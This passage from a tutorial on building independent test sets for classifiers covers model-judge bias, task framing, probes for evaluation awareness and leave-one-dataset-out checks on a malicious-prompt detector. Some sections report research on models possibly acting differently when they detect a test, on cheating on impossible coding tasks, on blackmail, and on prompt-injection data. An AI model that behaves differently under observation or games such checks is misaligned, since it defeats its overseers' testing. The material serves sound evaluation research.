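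A builder can avoid much of this by choosing a judge from a different family than the generator. But developers often don't disclose what they trained on, so a judge that seems unrelated may have been trained on the generator's output. An unrelated judge also has biases of its own. Using several judges from different families reduces the influence of each judge but doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

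People therefore still have to check a sample. If new labellers judge 200 randomly chosen answers, the team can estimate the model judge's rate of agreement with them to within about seven percentage points. The team should do this separately for answers from related and unrelated students, because a judge can agree well with people overall and still favour related students. The risk is smaller when questions have a definite answer. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on writing and programming, so a team with a small budget should use most of its human labels on writing and programming.

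## Changing how the task is framed

Items from new writers can still resemble the old ones if the writers get the old assignment or the model receives the items in the old form. *Framing* is how a task is presented, and a test builder can change it for the writers or for the model. Writer-facing framing is the assignment that item writers receive, such as "write a request that the chatbot should refuse". Model-facing framing is the form in which the tested model receives the finished item, such as a multiple-choice question or a chat message.

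### Right endings and wrong endings

The story cloze task shows how much an assignment can affect what people write. In this test of common sense, a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) describes how the test's makers showed crowdworkers the openings of 13,500 stories and asked for a "right ending" and a "wrong ending" to each. Raters judged the completed stories, and the makers kept only the 3,742 cases on which all the raters agreed. The same person wrote both endings to a story, so no system could choose between them by recognising a writer. The makers' baseline systems did little better than guessing.

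Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories. It used the length of each ending, short sequences of letters, and short sequences of words with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part of speech. They also included "original" endings, the last sentences of stories that one person had written from start to finish. Guessing would score 50%.

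| Endings to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong | 64.5% |
| Original and right | 68.5% |
| Original and wrong | 75.6% |

When the classifier chose between the two endings of each story, as in the real task, it scored 72.4%, within 2.3 points of the best system at the time. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, started with a name more often and contained more negative words, such as "hates".

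The classifier could often tell original endings from right endings, even though both make sense. Changing the assignment therefore changes how people write, even when the label stays the same. This is useful to a builder who wants different items, but it is a problem when each label has its own assignment, even if every writer produces both labels, as on the design sheet.

### Repairing the assignment

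Stricter instructions can reduce the problem. The instructions for COPA, another test of common sense, required writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored only 53.2% on it, although they note that COPA's small size may be part of the reason.

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried two new assignments. One asked for right and wrong endings as before, but with similar tone and nearly equal length. The other gave workers a complete story and asked them to edit the last sentence until the story no longer made sense, without simply adding "not". A classifier that saw only the endings scored 70.9% on endings from the stricter instructions and 69.5% when the wrong endings were edits. Three workers then checked each story, and the team kept those on which all three agreed. The finished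 test gave these results:

| | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best system on the original test | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The system that had previously scored best now did worse than a classifier that ignored the story. Much of its earlier success therefore probably came from the style of the endings. The human scores are less informative than they look, because both teams had discarded the stories that raters disagreed on.

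The revised test still contains shortcuts. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports a model that scored 82.0% on it with the whole story and 69.1% with the ending alone. This may be because workers edited only the wrong endings, so signs of editing could predict the label.

For the harmful-request test, the team can give writers a situation instead of a label, such as "Your neighbour's dog barks all night. What do you type to the chatbot?" One person may ask about earplugs and another about poison. Both had the same assignment, and labellers decide afterwards which request is harmful. Most people will write something harmless, so this method needs many more writers. A cheaper option is to have half the writers turn harmless requests into harmful ones with as few changes as possible, while the other half do the reverse, so that signs of editing appear under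 both labels.

### Questions from people who want to know

Question writers who can see the answer tend to borrow its words. A system can then find the right passage by matching words, without understanding the question. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared two ways of searching Wikipedia for answers. One used BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and the other used a search component trained for the paper. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

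| Dataset | What the question writer knew | Word matching | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The answer and the passage | 33.2 | 20.2 |
| TriviaQA | The answer | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| Natural Questions | Neither | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | Neither | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | Neither | 21.3 | 30.1 |

Word matching did better than trained search on the two datasets whose question writers knew the answer, but worse on the three whose questions came from people looking something up. A team that tested only on SQuAD, one of the first two, would have chosen the worse system for real users.

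The assignment may not explain the whole reversal, since the datasets also differ in their sources. SQuAD's questions come from only 536 documents, and Lee and colleagues say this makes the dataset unsuitable for trained search. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) also finds that SQuAD is the exception among five datasets, and conjectures that both the shared words and the small number of documents are responsible.

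Test set builders can ask people to write questions they don't know the answers to. For *TyDi QA* (2020), people asked about topics they found interesting but didn't know well. Such questions are often vague. Someone who asks what sugar is made from, for example, may want the chemical formula or the names of the plants. Somebody else then has to find the answers, usually with a search tool, and Lee and colleagues warn that this biases the dataset towards whatever the tool returns.

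### Changing the form that the model receives

Suppose the company also wants to test whether its chatbot refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It can present the same requests in several forms, but each new form could change what the test measures.

| What changes | One form | Another form | How the construct could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Choose "help" or "refuse" | Write a reply | A choice may show only that the model knows the policy, while a reply shows whether it follows it |
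| System prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) | None | The company's usual prompt | A prompt that describes the users as chemists may make some requests acceptable |
| Number of turns | One message | Four messages that lead up to the request | Earlier messages may reveal the user's purpose |
| Setting | Chat | Agentic task, in which the model acts through tools such as email | A model that can't operate the tools will look safe |
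| Wording | "Question 14. How would one…" | "hey how do i…" | The new wording may drop the detail that made the request harmful |

### Crossing format with context

A crossed design includes every combination of two features, so it can show which one a model relies on. For the engineer's collection, that would mean adding harmful requests without the opening line and harmless ones with it.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a crossed design to check research on whether language models can distinguish tests from real use. Much of this research relies on *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads a text). Researchers usually train a probe to separate exam-style test questions from casual messages by real users, so a probe that detects only the exam format will do very well.

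Devbunova separated format (exam-style or casual) from context (evaluation or deployment) and collected prompts for all four combinations:

- Exam-style evaluation prompts came from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics.
- Casual deployment prompts were the first messages of users' conversations in ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
- Casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
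- Exam-style deployment prompts were ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The exam questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova selected messages that matched the exam questions in length, with 1,076 prompts of each kind. Some of the rewritten prompts contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in, and Devbunova removed these. To separate layout from tone, Devbunova also had messages rewritten in academic language without the exam layout.

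The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on exam-style evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, while a second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows, for one layer of the model, how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation. Results at the other layers were similar.

| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
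|---|---|---|
| Exam-style, evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual, evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual, deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Exam-style, deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe averaged 99.4% accuracy on the two kinds of prompt it had trained on, but 51.1% across all four kinds, about the same as guessing. It classified almost none of the messages in academic language as evaluations, so it was detecting layout rather than formality. Removing the filled-in answers raised its error rate on rewritten multiple-choice prompts from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the problem.

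Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts it. The evidence is weaker here, because each kind of prompt has its own pipeline and the second probe was tested on a random split of the data. The second probe could have learned to recognise MuTual lines, which are also shorter, and text rewritten by DeepSeek-V3. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation, which is hard to explain if the second probe had learned what evaluations have in common.

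The labels are also doubtful. A user's question with four answer options added looks like an exam question, and it counts as "deployment" only because of where it came from. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same prompts to test how well language models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best open model scored 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on an ordinary set of conversations but 0.491 on these prompts. Much of this is because models relied on format, and some called nearly every exam-style prompt an evaluation, but doubtful labels would lower the scores too.

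A team has to control format in the test data as well as in the training data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They tested whether the probes could tell casual user messages from items in an honesty benchmark. The probes scored above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, but the messages and benchmark items also differ in format, which may account for part of that result.

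### The alignment midtraining study

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an effect that depended on the kind of test. The study examined whether training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems changes how it behaves. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished its general pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the aligned action, such as reporting a security flaw, and another on the same number of documents about systems that choose the misaligned action. The baseline skipped this step, known as midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

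| Form of test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action in a fictional scenario | The version with aligned documents scored highest and the one with misaligned documents lowest |
| Chat | Seven evaluations, including deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules | Both midtrained versions equalled or beat the baseline, with no consistent difference between them |
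| Agentic tasks | Covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems | No significant difference between the three averages |

Judging by the multiple-choice results alone, the documents seemed to shift the model's behaviour in the intended direction. In chat, even documents about misaligned AI seemed to help. On agentic tasks, neither kind of document made a clear difference, so a team that wants to make claims about agents needs agentic tests.

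The change of format doesn't fully explain why the effect faded, because the scenarios and graders changed too. Some of the multiple-choice questions had served as starting points for the training documents. The effect was smaller on textbook questions, which had the same format but were less similar to those documents, so content must matter as well. Each version was trained only once, so some differences may also be due to chance.

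OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped on chat by making alignment more prominent to the model, whichever action they described. It also says midtraining may have made the models better at recognising tests, which the study did not measure. To isolate the effect of format, a team would have to write each scenario as a multiple-choice question, a chat and an agentic task, and compare the three versions.

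Improvements from training can carry over to other forms of test. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues from June 2026, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution in synthetic conversations, which made up 5% of the data in that training stage. On 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, with various formats and graders, the model outperformed a baseline that had the same amount of training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations. This study rewarded behaviour, whereas the earlier one trained on documents about behaviour, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the form of the test.

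### Testing whether the construct has changed

A lower score under a new framing may mean that the model relied on the old one, or that the new one asks for something else. Paired items, which differ only in framing, help to separate these explanations:

1. Write two versions of each of 200 requests, for example one as an exam question and one as a chat message.
2. Have two labellers judge each version, and make sure that nobody sees both versions of the same request.
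3. Compare agreement between people who saw the same version with agreement between people who saw different versions. If these rates are 90% and 89%, the framing has hardly changed the labels. If they are 90% and 75%, it has changed what counts as the right answer for many requests.
4. If the labels hold, run the model on both versions and count the pairs in which it gets only one right.

Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the model gets both versions right in 150, only the exam version in 30, only the chat version in six and neither in 14. It scores 90% on the exam versions and 78% on the chat versions. If framing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to six would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

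Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, propose a more careful version of the model test. Each request comes with one of three otherwise identical prefixes, which describe it as part of a safety evaluation, a message from a live user or a standalone request. Each request also has two paraphrases, which show how much ordinary rewording changes the answers. The model that grades the answers doesn't see the prefix.

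In Burnat and Davidson's pilot with 20 requests, the model OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation prefix, 55.0% under the live-user prefix and 47.5% under the neutral one. The difference between evaluation and live user could easily be chance, but the difference between evaluation and neutral probably isn't (p = 0.007). They would have missed this effect without the neutral prefix. Several other models refused more under the live-user prefix than under the evaluation prefix. When another model regraded the answers, the contrast between models largely disappeared. Burnat and Davidson explain that one grader judged whether the model had helped with a harmful task and the other whether the text was unsafe. Changing the grader can therefore change what a test measures, even when the items stay the same. So far, a language model has checked whether the paraphrases had the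 same meaning, and a check by three people is planned.

Nayan and colleagues also added single sentences to 200 harmful requests and ran them on 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% of those described as a real situation and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader. Rerunning identical harmless prompts gave almost identical results, so random variation can't explain the drop. But describing the request as real had about the same effect as mentioning a grader, so the drop doesn't show that models behave better only when they notice a test. The results again depended on the grading method, since a keyword search detected almost none of these changes, while a language model detected 21 significant ones among 140 comparisons.

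The wording of a single sentence may have an effect separate from the framing, so a team should try several wordings of each framing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) does this with identical task text under framings such as a monitored trial, a private chat or live traffic from an application. Agentic tasks are harder to pair because the model's surroundings change as it works. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) starts from 50 records of real coding sessions. An auditing model recreates each session from the user's first message, and a judge compares the recreation with the original. This keeps the task fixed, but it measures how realistic the recreation looks, not whether the tested model performs equally well in both.

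Paired items can't replace the 2,000 new requests, because both versions of a pair have the same content. If the team takes that content from the training data, the pairs can measure reliance on framing but not how the system handles new requests. It is better to make the pairs from 200 of the new requests and report their scores separately.

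## Checking how independent the finished set is

Once the 2,000 new requests have labels, the team should check that the separation planned on its design sheet happened. Five checks find most problems. They go roughly from least to most effort, and the team should fix each problem before going on, because a failure in an early check makes the later ones hard to interpret.

### Lineage and duplicates

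The first check compares the lineage record with what people did. Someone who didn't run the collection goes through the design sheet row by row and asks for evidence, such as the recruiter's list or the log of removed items. The result is good if every row marked "must differ" has evidence and the two collections share only what the team meant to keep fixed. It is bad if one of those rows has a shared source or if nobody can document it. The review misses whatever people left out of the records, so if ten writers pasted in requests from a chatbot, the record will still list the writers as the authors.

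The next step is to search for duplicates. People should read some pairs just above and just below the similarity threshold, because the right threshold depends on the kind of text. In a good result, the few matches are stock phrases, and removing them hardly changes the score. A large number of matches suggests a common source that the lineage review missed, as with the test requests that STUN-Bench found in the training pool. The search doesn't catch loose paraphrases or shared habits.

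Fomin's audit of malicious prompts also measured similarity more broadly, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Average similarity was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets. If new requests resemble the training requests as closely as the training requests resemble one another, the two pipelines may share some habits.

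### Removing the essential part

A partial-input test removes the part of each item that a solver should need and measures how well a model can still predict the label. The classifiers that chose story endings without reading the story were tested this way. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) applied such a test to Yale Faces B, a collection of photos used for face recognition. The researchers kept only a square of 20 by 20 pixels from the top left corner of each photo. The squares didn't show the face, but a neural network still classified them far better than chance. The researchers also dropped the class "fruit" from another collection because its white backgrounds could reveal the label.

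For harmful requests, the essential part is what the person wants. The team can keep only the first three words of each request, or only its length and punctuation, and train a small classifier on what is left. It should do this in two ways:

- Train on the stripped training requests and test on the stripped new ones. This reveals shortcuts that work in both collections. In the engineer's data, the words "You are an" are enough to label a random split almost perfectly, but they should be useless on the new requests. With 2,000 requests, half of them harmful, a score between about 48% and 52% is compatible with guessing. A score of 65% would suggest that some habit has survived the change of pipeline.
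- Train and test within the new set, keeping each writer's requests together. This reveals shortcuts that the new set has introduced. They can't help a classifier that never trained on the set, but they will matter if someone later uses part of it for training.

A score above chance isn't always a fault, since the first few words of a request, such as "how to poison", can be enough to suggest that it's harmful. The test also misses shortcuts inside the essential part, for example when both groups of labellers always mark requests containing the word "knife" as harmful.

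### Guessing which collection an item came from

Next, the team mixes old and new items and trains a classifier to tell which collection each came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this idea in computer vision in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) reports that Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on simple visual features of images from 12 widely used datasets, and that it identified the right dataset with accuracy well above chance. This should have been difficult if every dataset had been a fair sample of the visual world. Torralba and Efros attributed the result to differences in scenes, photographic style and framing.

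Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which collection an image came from, using six much larger collections that were supposed to be more diverse. They tested the collections in groups of three, training a network on a million images from each collection and testing it on 10,000 others from each. For YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of the web), the network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible groups.

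The other four trios are the ones that contain both DataComp and LAION, the two collections taken from Common Crawl. Accuracy on them ranged from 62.8% to 72.1%. A network that always recognised the third collection and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so the actual network apparently had trouble telling them apart. A test builder can therefore treat low accuracy as a possible sign of a shared source.

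Liu and He also ran a control in which the "datasets" were random samples from a single dataset. The network could tell these samples apart only by memorising individual images, which became impractical as the number of images grew. A builder should run the same control by splitting the training collection in half at random. If the classifier can tell which half an unseen item came from, something is wrong with the set-up.

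High accuracy on unseen items shows that two collections differ, because a classifier couldn't otherwise identify the source reliably. But it doesn't show how they differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that 20 expert humans averaged 45.4% on Liu and He's first trio of datasets, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. This would be odd if the task required understanding the pictures. They argue that the networks often rely on image resolution. The collections have different typical image sizes, and resizing the images to one size leaves faint traces. In their experiments, networks could still identify the dataset when the images were computer-generated patterns without meaningful content.

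They then grouped real images using DINOv2, an image model that is less sensitive to such traces, and the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. This method probably understates how much the collections differ, because automatic grouping picks out the largest differences, such as dogs versus buildings, and can overlook small but consistent ones. Liu and He also found that what their network learned from identifying an image's dataset helped somewhat in recognising objects, which resizing traces would hardly explain. The collections therefore probably differ in content as well as in resizing traces.

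The game also works on text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) applies it to the web text that developers use for pretraining. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) use it to guess which model wrote a text. This version would suit a builder who has switched to a different generator.

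In the harmful-request test, a classifier could tell the two collections apart by a curly apostrophe, much as it could use resolution to separate collections of images. The collections can also differ in a harmless way while sharing the shortcut that matters. Suppose the new writers use emoji, but they also begin their harmful requests with the engineer's opening line, which someone has passed to them. A classifier could use the emoji to tell old requests from new 99% of the time, and a model could still do well on the new test by relying on the old shortcut.

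The team should therefore convert both collections to the same plain format and run the game separately on harmful and harmless requests, so that the mix of labels can't reveal the source. It should then check which words the classifier relies on. Accuracy that stays above chance is a good result if those words reflect rows marked "must differ", such as the template, and a bad one if they reflect something that should have stayed fixed, such as the language. Accuracy near 50% is ambiguous, because the pipelines may share a stage or may both have captured the same kind of request well. The game can't detect differences or similarities in labelling, because the classifier is given only the text.

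### Leaving out whole datasets

The most expensive check, leave-one-dataset-out testing, requires several collections and retrains the system once for each. With K datasets D₁, …, D_K, the score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = Metric(classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ).

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested the malicious-prompt benchmark this way in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper. The benchmark's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. The malicious ones include harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of tools. Two datasets use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them and left out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The main classifier is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

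Fomin measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary cross-validation, the classifier trains on four fifths of the prompts and is scored on the rest, with every dataset represented in both parts. Its AUC was 0.996, compared with 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A smaller training set can't explain the drop in AUC, since leaving out even the largest dataset removes less data than cross-validation does.

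The gap appeared with all four models whose activations Fomin used:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The scores in the last row imply a gap of about 16.9 points, not 16.5. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin also chose the layer that did best on left-out datasets, which probably makes these gaps slightly too small.

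Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each. These figures are for Llama:

| Dataset | Malicious | Items in its own test set | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
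| Enron | 0% | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The average gap is a poor predictor of the gap on any one dataset. The Llama classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool output, while the classifier for the smallest Qwen model detected none.

Fomin also tested whether a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from. It named the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing at random among the 18 datasets. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive for any given text. With the raw activations behind the 0.912 result, accuracy was 89.1%.

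Fomin then tried seven ways to make the malicious-prompt classifier rely less on the dataset:

| Attempted fix | Change in points on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
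| Give the categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Set 22 dataset-dependent features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of these methods nearly closes the gap. The changes appear to be measured in accuracy and the gap in AUC, so the comparison is rough, but the changes are small either way. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

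Removing 16 directions is the most informative attempt. It raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions barely changed accuracy on average. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help the classifier recognise attacks too. This makes it hard to remove the dataset information without making the classifier worse at recognising attacks, which is a reason to collect different data instead of trying to repair the classifier afterwards.

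Fomin doesn't claim to have found the cause of the gap. Of the 50 most influential autoencoder features for Llama, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them.

### How much of the gap is real

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one label, like the two halves of the engineer's collection, and this could inflate the gap. To address this, Fomin reports a gap of 12.5 points on five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. That is good evidence that the loss also affects mixed datasets. But Fomin doesn't make clear whether the single-label datasets were still in the training data, where the classifier could have learned the same shortcuts from them. Fomin also reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which can't be the main classifier's loss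 in accuracy. That classifier averaged 74% on these six datasets when they were left out, so it could have lost at most 26 points.

The accuracies also depend on the classifier's fixed threshold of 0.5, above which it labels a prompt malicious. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a badly placed threshold rather than an inability to rank malicious prompts above benign ones. The threshold doesn't explain the largest gap, which is on jayavibhav, because using 0.5 there lowered F1 by less than one point.

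AUC needs no threshold, but the AUC of 0.912 was calculated by pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each ranks its own prompts well. Among the mixed datasets, where AUC can be calculated separately, it ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard.

The two accuracies for each dataset also come from different items. For example, Mosscap's own test set has 27,728 prompts, while the left-out score uses a pool of 10,114. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to account for 20 points, but it could create or hide a gap of one or two. On deepset, 2.5 points is about three prompts. The comparison between cross-validation and left-out datasets is cleaner because both AUCs cover the whole benchmark.

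A left-out dataset may also contain a new kind of attack, so part of the gap can come from a change in the task. Related datasets shrink the gap. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and when Fomin left out one, the other usually stayed in training. Accuracy on the two was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when Fomin left out both. Fomin warns that the method understates the loss in real use when datasets were made in similar ways. If the datasets don't resemble real traffic, it can overstate or understate the loss. The collection-guessing game can show which datasets are too similar to count as separate tests.

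A team with several training datasets can use the same method to check its new test set. A good result is a score on the new set about as low as the system's scores on left-out datasets. If the new set's score is nearly as high as the score on a random split, while the left-out scores are much lower, the new set may be related to something in training. The team can then remove the training datasets one at a time and see which removal lowers the score on the new set. The check misses patterns that all the datasets share, and Fomin notes that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. The engineer can't run this check on the original data, because removing either the harmful prompts or the office email would leave only one label.

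### What to publish about separation

Most teams report only the checks that their test set passed. Two recent papers also state what their checks didn't rule out.

In *CULTURE-CMT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of 572 Chinese social-media comments for translation into English. They fine-tuned a translation model on 1.2 million other comments and trained a second model to grade translations. In an appendix, they list each collection with its size, its role and what it is separate from. They note that all the data come from the same month, so the test doesn't measure performance on later material. They also warn that separate collections may still contain related posts, threads or recurring expressions.

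Wu and colleagues also disclose an overlap in grading. A grader that helped improve the translation model's training data followed the same criterion as the one that scored the test. Their model ranked first, but they say the shared criterion is not independent human confirmation of that ranking. The abstract describes the training data only as "benchmark-disjoint" and doesn't mention these overlaps.

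Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose-to-Generate*, trained a model to find defects such as malformed hands in generated images, then used it to improve an image generator. They made the test images and prompts in a separate batch after finalizing the training data, and checked for copies by comparing exact image hashes, visual similarity and prompts. They state that these checks reduce leakage but don't show that the test distribution is unrelated to the training distribution. Because the defect-finding model had also supplied the training reward, they added other judges. The share of test images without defects rose from 62.2% to 85.6% as judged by the defect-finding model, and from 42.2% to 74.8% as judged by HumanRefiner, an outside model. Both improvements are large, but they aren't directly comparable because HumanRefiner judges only human figures.

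A team that publishes a separately built test set should put the following next to the score:

1. The claim in one sentence, and the design sheet with each row marked as different, shared or unknown.
2. The method and threshold of the duplicate search, the number of items removed, and the score before and after removal.
3. The partial-input scores, with the score that guessing would give.
4. The accuracy of the collection-guessing classifier before and after cleaning up the format, the result of the random-halves control, and the main clues it used.
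5. Any leave-one-dataset-out scores, separately for each dataset, with the number of items, the share of each label and the threshold.
6. The kinds of overlap that the team didn't check or couldn't rule out.

For the harmful-request classifier, the last entry might read: "No writer or labeller worked on both collections. Both collections use the company's definition of harm. We don't know whether the writers took ideas from public lists of harmful requests. We lost the recruitment records for the people who wrote 14 of the requests."

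## Reading a difference between the old score and the new one

Suppose the company has improved its training data, and a new version of the classifier scores 92% on a random split and 80% on the 2,000 new requests, a pipeline gap of 12 points. A lower score on a new test set has at least six possible causes, and several can operate at once, so shortcuts may not account for all 12 points.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
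|---|---|---|
| Lost shortcuts | Harmful requests were longer than harmless ones in the training data but not in the new set | Move some new requests into training and see whether the score on the rest recovers |
| Tuning to the old test | The team tried 50 versions and kept the one that did best on the old test | Score some versions that nobody chose by their old score |
| Harder items | More of the new requests only hint at the harm | See whether people and unrelated models lose points too |
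| Noisier labels | The new labellers work faster and make more mistakes | Relabel a sample with care |
| Changed construct | The new labellers treat questions about picking locks as harmless | Have both groups label the same requests |
| Chance | The writers happened to pick difficult topics | Calculate the margin of error |

The first check is the augmentation test that Geva and colleagues used on writers.

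### Three parts of the gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a gap into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution of items that its pipeline produces, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new set. If A is a model's accuracy on each of these, then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′).

(Recht and colleagues use error rates, which reverses the signs.)

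- A_S − A_D is the adaptivity gap. It is the amount by which the old score overstates accuracy on fresh items from the old pipeline, because developers used the old test to choose or train the model.
- A_D − A_D′ is the distribution gap, the difference that would remain with unlimited items from both pipelines.
- A_D′ − A_S′ is the sampling error of the new set. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap.

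A team can measure only the total difference between the scores and estimate the sampling error. The distribution gap also combines four of the six causes, since lost shortcuts, harder items, noisier labels and a changed construct all alter the distribution. A team therefore can't use the formula to work out how much of the difference is due to shortcuts.

Researchers first compared old and new scores to find out whether years of competition on the same test had inflated the old ones. They rebuilt well-known test sets, copying the original pipelines as closely as they could. A builder who changes a pipeline on purpose can also use their results to see how far scores can move even when the pipeline is meant to stay the same.

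### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to test image classifiers for about a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, with the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
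|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most one point. Tuning is also unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, later models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, but they generally lost less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues note that this argument doesn't rule out tuning that caused about the same drop for every model.

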